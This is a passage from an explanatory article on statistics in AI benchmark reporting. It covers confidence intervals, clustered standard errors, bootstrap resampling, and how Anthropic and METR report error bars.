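Only three researchers, or 3%, rejected all six statements. The first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, did about as well as the researchers. People who rated their own knowledge of statistics more highly did no better. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three statements on average, fewer than any group did. The researchers' most common error was to treat the interval as a significance test, even though a confidence interval does not need a null hypothesis. If AI developers read their error bars the same way, replacing p-values with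 error bars will change less than reformers hope.

Like the p-value questionnaire, this one contained no true statements, so anyone inclined to answer "true" would look confused. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argued that this design alone could have produced the result, and they repeated the study with two correct statements added. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, about 50% to 80% of Spanish first-year students in that replication still accepted each of the original false statements.

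The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich disputed some of the "errors", arguing that several of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". They also pointed to statistics textbooks that use nearly the same words as the statement about being 95% confident, so a researcher who had learned that sentence from a textbook would have been marked wrong for repeating it.

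### Is it wrong to be "95% sure"?

In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) use the name "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The 95% is how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over repeated samples. The data may show that a particular interval is much more or much less trustworthy than average.

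In their example, a lost submarine is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two air bubbles rise from random points along its length. The hatch has a 50% chance of lying between the bubbles, because each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of it. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position.

Suppose the bubbles appear 9 metres apart. They must have come from opposite ends of the submarine, so the hatch is certainly between them. If they appear half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, and the interval covers only about 5% of that stretch. A rescuer who was "50% sure" that the hatch was between the bubbles would badly misjudge the chances in both cases. The narrow interval is also less informative, although most people read a short bar as a sign of precision.

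Arawjo explains the same distinction in a footnote but calls it "pedantic" and "largely irrelevant for practical decision-making", because confidence intervals and credible intervals usually have almost the same endpoints when datasets are large. Albers, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2018), in *Credible Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion for the two most common situations, as long as the Bayesian analysis uses a standard "objective" prior. Morey and colleagues concede that the two intervals coincide when a researcher estimates the mean of a bell curve with a suitable prior, but they reply that nobody should assume this in other cases without checking.

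Arawjo is right about typical benchmark scores. The model that passed 160 of 267 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 54.0% to 65.8%, which is within 0.2 points of the credible interval with a flat prior. Being "95% sure" of that range is harmless if the reader has no other information about the model. Reading a standard error as a 95% interval is a far bigger mistake, because bars of one standard error contain the true score about 68% of the time, not 95%.

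Confidence and credible intervals can differ in small samples. If a model passes 6 of 10 questions, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of 30% to 90%, while the credible interval with a flat prior is 31% to 83%. Repeated runs can cause a mild version of the submarine problem. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark five times and the scores happen to be half as spread out as usual. The standard 95% interval for the average is then half its usual width. In such cases it contains the true average only about 83% of the time, so someone who knows the normal spread from earlier tests should not be 95% sure of it.

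More elaborate statistical models can also make the two kinds of interval differ. Nalborczyk, Bürkner and Williams (2019) make this objection to Albers and colleagues in *Pragmatism should Not be a Substitute for Statistical Literacy*. Their objection could apply to methods like the one Keller and colleagues used to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

The two sides largely agree on reporting. Arawjo asks developers to always label their error bars, and Morey and colleagues tell researchers never to publish a confidence interval without naming the procedure that produced it. In the submarine example, a 50% interval half a metre wide may reflect very precise information or almost none, depending on the procedure.

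### Bar charts and gradient plots

The way a chart is drawn also affects how people read the uncertainty. Correll and Gleicher tested this in three online experiments with 240 members of the public. In one, participants saw a series of charts, such as a poll result with its 95% confidence interval, and rated how likely it was that the election result would fall at a point marked by a red dot. A dot 5 points below the average is as likely as a dot 5 points above it, but people who saw bar charts rated the lower dots, which were inside the coloured bar, as more likely. A reader who sees a bar rising to 60% with an error bar of ±3 may likewise find a true score of 57% easier to believe than 63%.

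The bias was not significant for charts that looked the same above and below the average. One was the gradient plot, a band of colour that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. Another was the violin plot, a shape that is wider at more likely values. People who saw these charts also bet in the direction of the average slightly more often, in 88% to 89% of trials compared with 83% for bar charts.

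Putting the margin of error in the text did not solve the problem. In another experiment, participants saw a plain bar chart with the margin of error and the possible result written underneath. The bias disappeared and these participants were more confident in their answers, but only 62% of their predictions followed the average, compared with 92% when the chart had error bars. Charts that give the ± only in a caption may have the same problem.

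Correll and Gleicher acknowledge that the practical effect of better charts is hard to determine, because nothing was at stake for the participants. Some differences were small. When people compared two averages, bar charts raised their confidence by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

Arawjo has adapted the gradient plot for AI evaluations. The band is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. For a score of 60% with a standard error of 3 points, the solid part would run from 54.1% to 65.9%, and the colour would nearly vanish at about 50% and 70%. The fading discourages readers from assuming that every value inside the bar is possible and every value outside it is ruled out. A gradient plot still needs a label, because the colour doesn't show whether the solid part is a 95% interval or one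 standard error.

### Averages and single outcomes

Hofman and colleagues found that even an accurately labelled confidence interval can mislead people asking about individual outcomes. They asked members of the public to imagine a contest in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, while the standard one slid 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

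Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which extended only about 1 metre either side because they were based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and extended about 30 metres either side. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals estimated that the special boulder would win 86% of the time and were willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals estimated 67% and were willing to pay 50. A person who maximised expected winnings would pay 17.5.

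When the caption described both kinds of interval, the difference in what people would pay fell from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. In a second experiment, participants drew the distribution of slides they expected. Those who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but made the slides too similar, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres. They had taken a precise estimate of the average to mean that individual slides varied little.

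These participants were lay people, but in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report the same confusion among experts. A prediction interval would not help with a pass/fail benchmark, because each result is either 0 or 100%, but the confusion can still arise. Suppose two models pass 60% and 64% of a benchmark with so many questions that the error bars almost disappear. If their successes are unrelated, only the better model passes on about 26% of questions, only the weaker model passes on 22%, and both pass or both fail on 53%. A user with one task to complete would barely notice the difference between the models, even though the error bars are tiny.

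## What the sample size counts

A reader can often work out what an unlabelled error bar means from the sample size, n, but only if n counts questions. Evaluation reports also use n for other things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 19.09% (± 0.92, n=5) on 1,235 legal tasks, where 5 must be the number of times the model went through the whole set. The card also reports a score for Mythos 5.1 on a general capability index with n=46, without defining n there. The index combines results from many benchmarks, so 46 is probably how many it includes. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, but these were five trials on each of only 50 categories of crash.

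The choice of unit matters because a standard error depends on how many independent results a score is based on. An evaluator learns less about a model's general ability from ten trials of one question, or from ten questions about the same text, than from one trial each of ten unrelated questions. Counting related results as independent when setting n in √(p(1 − p)/n) can make the standard error several times too small.

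### More trials or more questions

Miller's split of the variance shows what extra trials can achieve. If a benchmark has n questions and the model gets K trials at each, then

variance of the score = (Q + R/K) / n

Q is the variance in the model's pass rate across questions, and R is the average variance between trials of the same question. The standard error for generalized accuracy is the square root of the whole expression. Extra trials shrink only the run-to-run part, R/K, while extra questions shrink both parts.

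Miller considers a case where the model's pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes Q 1/12 and R 1/6. The table applies these values to a benchmark of 100 questions.

| Trials per question | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Formula with every trial counted as a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
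| 4 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

The first few trials reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy a good deal, but no number of trials can bring it below 2.9 points. Adding questions is a better use of the same effort. Asking 200 questions once gives a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as asking 100 questions four times, with half as many answers to grade.

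With ten trials per question, an evaluator who treats the 1,000 answers as 1,000 questions gets an error bar of 1.6 points, half the correct size for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, 1.6 points is slightly too large because it includes some variance from the choice of questions.

An evaluator can get a correct standard error by averaging the trials of each question, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions. This accounts for both the variation between questions and the variation between trials of the same question, however many trials there are.

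When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, an evaluator can also eliminate run-to-run noise by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as its score for each question.

Miller also advises against the shortcut of lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable word, so on a true/false question it is either always right or always wrong. If its pass rates were spread evenly before, Q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 100 questions is then 5.0 points, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the true average, so that even a precise estimate would be of the wrong quantity. In another of Miller's examples, the true average rises from 67% to 75%.

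### Groups of related questions

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too.

The clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences, corrects for this. The evaluator takes each question's result minus the overall average, adds up these differences within each group, and squares each group's total. Then

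clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / n

where n is still the number of questions. Suppose a model scores 64% on 400 questions, four about each of 100 texts. If results on the same text are unrelated, the differences partly cancel within each group, and the formula gives about 2.4 points, the same as without groups. If the model always gets all four questions about a text right or all four wrong, nothing cancels. The formula then gives 4.8 points, as if the benchmark had only 100 questions.

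Miller calculated both kinds of standard error from the results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The loss is much smaller for RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams. It has only three or four questions per passage, compared with about 16 in DROP, and a model's results on questions about the same passage also seem to be less alike. Miller thought the Llama 3 intervals for reading benchmarks were too narrow. He recommends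 reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

For groups of equal size, a formula from survey research gives the ratio directly:

ratio = √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. ρ is 0 if results in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In MGSM, m is 10, so a ratio of 1.88 implies that ρ is about 0.28.

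### The same number of questions from fewer sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) directly tests how much groups matter. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same.

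| Templates × problems from each | Spread of the score (standard deviation) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide from end to end in every row. A report that gives only "n = 100" would therefore show the same error bar for all four designs, although the score is more than three times as variable in the last row as in the first. About three quarters of the variance came from differences between templates, so further versions of the same problem added little information.

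Programming tasks from the same source resemble each other much less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu analysed 129 public sets of results and found that typically only 3.4% of the variance lay between projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the spread from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from data, and it can differ between models on the same benchmark.

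A clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are only a few groups, because so few give little information about how much groups differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and uses it to widen the ordinary error bar. For ten templates, this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the corrected 95% intervals for ten templates contained the true score only 76% of the time.

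Evaluators can also make error bars too long by correcting for groups when they shouldn't. Groups add uncertainty only if another benchmark of the same kind would contain different ones. MATH-500 has 35 combinations of mathematical subject and difficulty level. Qiu found that these combinations explain much of the variance, but when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals still contained the true score 99% of the time.

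### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Repeated trials of the same question also form a group, just as questions about the same text do. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 show how much this can matter. The benchmark has 66 command-line tasks, ranging from computational biology to formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 attempted each task 10 times, for a total of 660 trials, and the other three models attempted each task 15 times, for a total of 990 each. Anthropic gives a standard error of "±1.6-2 points for every model".

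That passage does not state a formula, but one can be reconstructed from the scores. The table compares the stated figures with two calculations, for this benchmark and for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a separate set of 70 scientific research tasks. The "all trials independent" column uses the number of trials as n. The "all or nothing" column uses the number of tasks as n and assumes that a model either always solves a task or never does, which gives the largest possible standard error for generalized accuracy.

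| Benchmark and model | Score | Trials | All trials independent | All or nothing | Stated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | | | | | **1.6–2** |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 | 1.9 | 6.0 | |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | |
| **Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1** | | | | | **3.5–4.5** |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 700 | 1.9 | 6.0 | |
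| Opus 5 | 29.0% | 840 | 1.6 | 5.4 | |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | 700 | 1.6 | 5.2 | |

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the stated range is almost exactly what an evaluator would get by treating every trial as independent. A correct standard error for generalized accuracy could be that small only if each model solved nearly every task at about the same rate. Even with a standard error of 2 points, the top of the stated range, the standard deviation of solve rates across tasks would be only about 5 points for Mythos 5.1 and about 10 for the other models. Such small variation is hard to believe for a benchmark that mixes physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs.

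The 2-point error bar may be meant for benchmark accuracy, in which case it is, if anything, slightly too large. Benchmark accuracy would also suit Anthropic's comparison of its scores with the public leaderboard, which uses the same tasks. But the passage does not specify what the error bar applies to, and a reader who wants to know how good Mythos 5.1 is at command-line work in general could easily assume it applies to that.

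### Terminal-Bench-Science

The stated error bars of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science are at least twice as large as the trials alone would give, but smaller than they would be if a model always solved or always failed each task. A calculation based on tasks should produce error bars in this range. Anthropic reports that on two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, and concludes that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

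If the standard error of 4.5 points is for Fable 5.1, differences between tasks account for about 92% of the variance of its score. Running 100 trials per task instead of 10 would reduce the standard error only to about 4.3 points, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 3.2.

Anthropic says the standard error for the science tasks is roughly double that of Terminal-Bench 4.0 "despite similar trial counts", and attributes this to the large differences between the science tasks. If the reconstruction is right, the two standard errors measure different things, and at least part of the gap comes from the change of method. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 differ as much as the science tasks do, its standard error for generalized accuracy is also about 4 points. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 would then run from about 53% to 69%, instead of 57% to 65%.

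Neither the passage on Terminal-Bench 4.0 nor the one on Terminal-Bench-Science states a formula. Anthropic is more explicit elsewhere in the card. When it compares AI agents working alone and in teams, for example, it says it computed the 95% intervals from the variance in scores across tasks. A similar half-sentence beside the two Terminal-Bench results would have made clear what the sample size counts.

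### Why the usual formula fails on small benchmarks

Even with the right unit, n can be too small for the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem and so needs many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks often don't meet this condition, because difficult ones are expensive to write and therefore small. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems.

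They tested the usual method on simulated results, for which they knew the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly from 0 to 100%. For each score, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. The usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller benchmarks.

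Because the formula estimates noise from the observed score, it can understate the noise. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% and an evaluator gives it 20 questions. The model has a 12% chance of passing all 20, in which case the formula gives a standard error of zero and an error bar of zero length. Mainly for this reason, the usual 95% interval in this example contains the true rate only 88% of the time.

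The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the model with a true pass rate of 90%, a Wilson interval contains that rate 96% of the time. The table shows the intervals that several methods give for a model that passes 18 of 20 questions.

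| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 76.9% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 69.6% to 97.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% |

The usual formula gives an interval that includes impossible scores above 100% and leaves out plausible ones near 70%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, both of which take a few lines of code. The Wilson interval assumes one pass-or-fail result per question, so an evaluator with repeated trials cannot just enter the number of trials as n.

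They also simulated groups of related questions. On small benchmarks, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own pass rate worked at every size.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from the same flat distribution that the intervals use as a prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. The Wilson interval has no prior, so its success is better evidence. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true scores came from other distributions or were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The mismatch with the prior made some Bayesian intervals too wide on small benchmarks, but they generally covered the true score at least as often as the usual intervals did.

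Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula is good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods take almost no extra effort. They deliberately set no exact threshold. Keller and colleagues' result on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, suggests that the usual formula can be adequate with fewer than "a few hundred" questions.

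At 100 questions, a 95% interval that is right 92.5% of the time is only about 9% too short, as if it were made with 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Counting trials or related questions as independent can shrink an error bar to a half or a third of its correct length, so an evaluator with 66 tasks and 990 trials should first decide what to count as an independent observation.

### The direction of the error

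Counting trials as questions makes error bars too short for claims about questions of that kind in general. The formula for groups also gives the size of this error, with the number of trials per question, K, in place of the number of questions per group:

correct standard error / reported standard error = √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between questions. With 15 trials per task, as in most of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, the correct standard error is 2.8 times the reported one if half the variance lies between tasks, and 3.9 times if all of it does.

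Counting every trial as a separate question understates the standard error, and the understatement grows as the evaluator runs more trials per task. With 100 trials on each of the 66 tasks, an evaluator who counted this way would report a standard error of about 0.6 points for a score near 60%. If half of the variance lay between tasks, the correct standard error for generalized accuracy would be more than 4 points.

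## What a bootstrap resamples

An evaluator can also estimate an error bar by simulation, without a formula such as √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the data already collected and measures how much the score varies between them. It works even for results that have no simple formula, such as the point at which a fitted curve crosses 50%. The evaluator still has to choose whether to draw questions or trials, and this choice matters as much as it does when setting n.

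### How the bootstrap works

1. Draw one result at random from the data, record it and put it back. Repeat until the new sample, or resample, is as large as the original.
2. Compute the score of the resample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times and keep all the scores.
4. Report either the standard deviation of these scores, which estimates the standard error, or the range that contains the middle 95% of them, which serves as a 95% confidence interval.

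The collected data stand in for the population they came from. If the data closely resemble that population, the score varies between resamples about as much as it would between new samples from the population.

In an exercise from Stanford, the data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Each resample draws three numbers, putting each one back before the next draw, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible resamples. Six contain each number once, in some order, and have the original average of 5. The other 21 repeat a number and have a different average. The bootstrap estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of all 27 averages, 1.7. If the numbers were not put back, every resample would contain the same three numbers, and the error bar would have zero length.

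A real benchmark has far too many possible resamples to list, so a computer draws some at random, and the estimated standard error differs slightly each time. *Error statistics from the bootstrap*, part of the manual for the statistical modelling program Stan, gives an example of several runs of 100 resamples from the same data. The estimate is typically off by about 7% with 100 resamples and about 1% with 5,000, so it takes little computation to remove most of this noise.

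Readers of a chart labelled "bootstrapped error bars" cannot tell which unit the evaluator resampled, or whether the bars show a standard error or the middle 95% of the scores.

### Three error bars from the same data

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 50 mathematics problems. On any attempt, it has an 80% chance of solving each of the 25 easier problems and a 20% chance of solving each of the 25 harder ones. It scores 50%. An evaluator could bootstrap the 500 results in three ways:

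| What the evaluator draws | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials within each problem | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points | Benchmark accuracy |
| Trials from one pool of 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points | Neither |
| Whole problems, each with its 10 trials | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points | Generalized accuracy |

To resample trials within problems, the evaluator draws 10 results with replacement from each problem's 10. Every resample contains all 50 problems, so differences between the resampled scores reflect only run-to-run noise.

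When the evaluator draws whole problems, a typical resample leaves out more than a third of them and repeats others. One resample may have 30 easier problems and 20 harder ones, for a score of about 56%, while another has 22 easier and 28 harder, for about 46%. This imitates Miller's random draw of questions from a larger population.

If the evaluator pools the trials, a resample might contain 14 trials of one problem and 6 of another. This never happens when the model repeats the benchmark, so the standard error is slightly too large for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the same standard error is less than half the correct figure, because pooling counts every trial as a separate question.

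The error bar on this score could therefore be anywhere from ±1.8 to ±9.0 points. A 95% interval from resampling pooled trials (±4.4) would look almost the same as one standard error from resampling whole problems (±4.6). A reader who mistook either for a 95% interval for generalized accuracy would see a bar about half as wide as it should be.

*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, simulates a model sorting items into four categories. It first sets the target, a single-run accuracy of 70%, and then compares several ways of bootstrapping repeated runs. In two of the results, the method went wrong because it described a different quantity from the one Indeed wanted.

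Drawing within problems also understates the standard error when there are few trials. The bootstrap treats the average of the observed trials as the true pass rate, but the trials tend to be closer to their own average than to the true rate. With K trials per problem, this multiplies the standard error by about √((K − 1)/K). The reduction is 5% with 10 trials, so an actual bootstrap of the 50 problems would give about 1.7 points instead of 1.8. With two trials, the reduction is 29%. With one trial per problem, every draw gives the same result, so the standard error is zero.

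### Anthropic's "within problems" label

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes a label that Anthropic has put on benchmark results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Arawjo asks whether the bars show a clustered standard error or a confidence interval and, if they show an interval, at what confidence level.

Taken literally, "within problems" means that Anthropic's error bars leave out the differences between problems, which a standard error clustered by problem would include. The bars therefore describe accuracy on the benchmark itself. The label doesn't specify whether they show one standard error or a confidence interval, which in the 50-problem example would be ±1.8 and ±3.5 points respectively.

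If the report also gives the number of problems, n, and the number of trials of each, K, a reader can work out the standard error for generalized accuracy too. For pass/fail grades with equal numbers of trials, the score fixes the total variance, and the within-problem standard error, s, shows how much of it is run-to-run noise. The rest comes from differences between problems:

standard error for generalized accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n − (K − 1)s²)

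In the example, p(1 − p)/n is 0.005 and 9 × 0.018² is about 0.0029, so the answer is again 4.6 points. A reader can also use the formula to catch a misread bar. Taking ±3.5 as the standard error makes the number under the square root negative, so ±3.5 must be something else. Anthropic could make this calculation possible by adding a few words to the label, such as "one standard error, 50 problems, 10 trials each".

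Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has the opposite gap. Captions for several benchmarks give the confidence level (95%) and the number of runs (five), but not which sources of variation the interval covers. One of these benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro, has 1,581 tasks in which a model must find a particular button or menu in a screenshot. Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools. An interval for run-to-run noise alone would be at most ±0.9 points. An interval that also covered the choice of tasks would be between ±0.9 and ±2.0 points, depending on how consistently the model handled each task across runs.

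### Anthropic's behavioral audit

In some evaluations, failing to describe how the error bars were calculated can do only limited damage. For its automated behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had other AI models investigate how the model behaves in simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with fraud. A judge model then scored each investigation on several dozen measures. The audit included about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and two investigator models each worked through the conversation scenarios once. The charts show average scores "with 95% CI", but the captions do not explain how Anthropic calculated the intervals.

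Two investigations of the same scenario are likely to give similar results. If Anthropic treated all 4,100 as independent, whether with a bootstrap or a formula, its intervals are too short for claims about scenarios of this kind in general. But the groups are tiny. The formula for groups, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), becomes √(1 + ρ) when m = 2, and ρ cannot exceed 1:

| Share of variance between scenarios (ρ) | Correct length ÷ reported length |
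|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.41 |

At worst, this mistake makes an error bar too short by a factor of about 1.4, compared with nearly 4 for 15 trials per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A cautious reader could allow for the mistake by lengthening every bar in the audit by 41%.

The limit holds only if the scenarios don't form larger groups and Anthropic pooled the investigations. Anthropic describes the list as largely handwritten, and if it contained 20 variations on one kind of fraud, m would be 40 and the bar could be much too short. If Anthropic instead sampled within scenarios, as in its benchmark label, the bars would leave out all differences between scenarios, and there would be no fixed limit. The bars would have zero length if both investigations of each scenario gave the same score.

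### How METR bootstraps time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a much fuller account of its bootstrap. It measures each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. Length here means how long a skilled human would take. METR explains its calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its test suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempted each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

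1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half. Each task in a large family has less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single tasks.

For the confidence interval, METR draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each of those families, and then attempts at each of those tasks. It recomputes the weights and fits a new curve to every resample. The interval from this hierarchical bootstrap includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks as well as run-to-run noise.

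Drawing at every level tends to make the interval a little too wide, at least for a simple average. If an evaluator drew whole problems in the 50-problem example and then drew trials within each one, the standard error would be about 4.9 points instead of 4.6. Each problem's result already contains run-to-run noise, and drawing trials adds more.

METR's intervals are very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a test suite that the best models had nearly mastered. The tasks ranged from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. In some resamples, most of the long tasks are ones Opus 4.6 can solve. The fitted curve has then barely fallen by the end of the suite, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest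 task.

A model's results also differ greatly between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it made eight attempts at each task and solved the rest half of the time, differences between tasks would account for about 94% of the variance of its average score on these tasks. Resampling only the attempts, and not the tasks, would make the error bar about a quarter as long.

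A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the five machine learning research tasks in RE-Bench. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

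Even this interval leaves out uncertainty in the human time for each task. METR treats these times as exact, although it estimates that only 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty and found that the intervals grew by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the human times were all too long or too short by an amount typical of the differences between people, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

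A bootstrap also repeats any mistake in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's curve fitting contained an error, and correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the error, because METR fitted the curve the same way to every resample. METR also tried other reasonable curves and found that the results generally stayed within the original intervals.

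METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the earlier suite.

### Where the bootstrap fails

*The bootstrap*, a textbook lesson, says that the method "usually, but not always, works well". The method works badly when a benchmark has few questions or a score is near 0% or 100%, because a resample can contain only results already observed.

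If a model passes all 20 questions on a small benchmark, every resample also scores 100%, so the error bar has zero length. The error bar also has zero length if the model fails all 20. If the model passes 19, about 36% of the resamples leave out the one failure. The bootstrap then gives a 95% interval of 85% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. For a model with a true pass rate of 90%, bootstrap intervals based on 20 questions are no more reliable than those from the usual formula.

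The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems. Claude Mythos Preview attempted each of the 2026 problems 10 times and scored 97.6%. Suppose all the marks it lost were on one problem, where it averaged about 86%. If an evaluator bootstrapped whole problems, about a third of the resamples would leave out that problem and score 100%. No resample could score below about 86%, and the 95% interval would run from about 93% to 100%.

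If the model could not solve one problem at all on next year's paper, it would score 83% at most. The interval does not account for this possibility because none of the six resampled problems was like that. Even a million resamples would not help. The evaluator would need results on more problems, perhaps from earlier years' papers, provided the model had not seen them in training.

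## When two models can be said to differ

Most readers of an evaluation report want to know which of two models is better. An error bar beside each score is not enough to tell them, because the uncertainty of the difference also depends on how often the two models pass and fail the same questions, which the error bars don't show.

### One set of results, three conclusions

Suppose models A and B each make one attempt at the same 400 unrelated questions:

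| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 196 | 60 | 256 |
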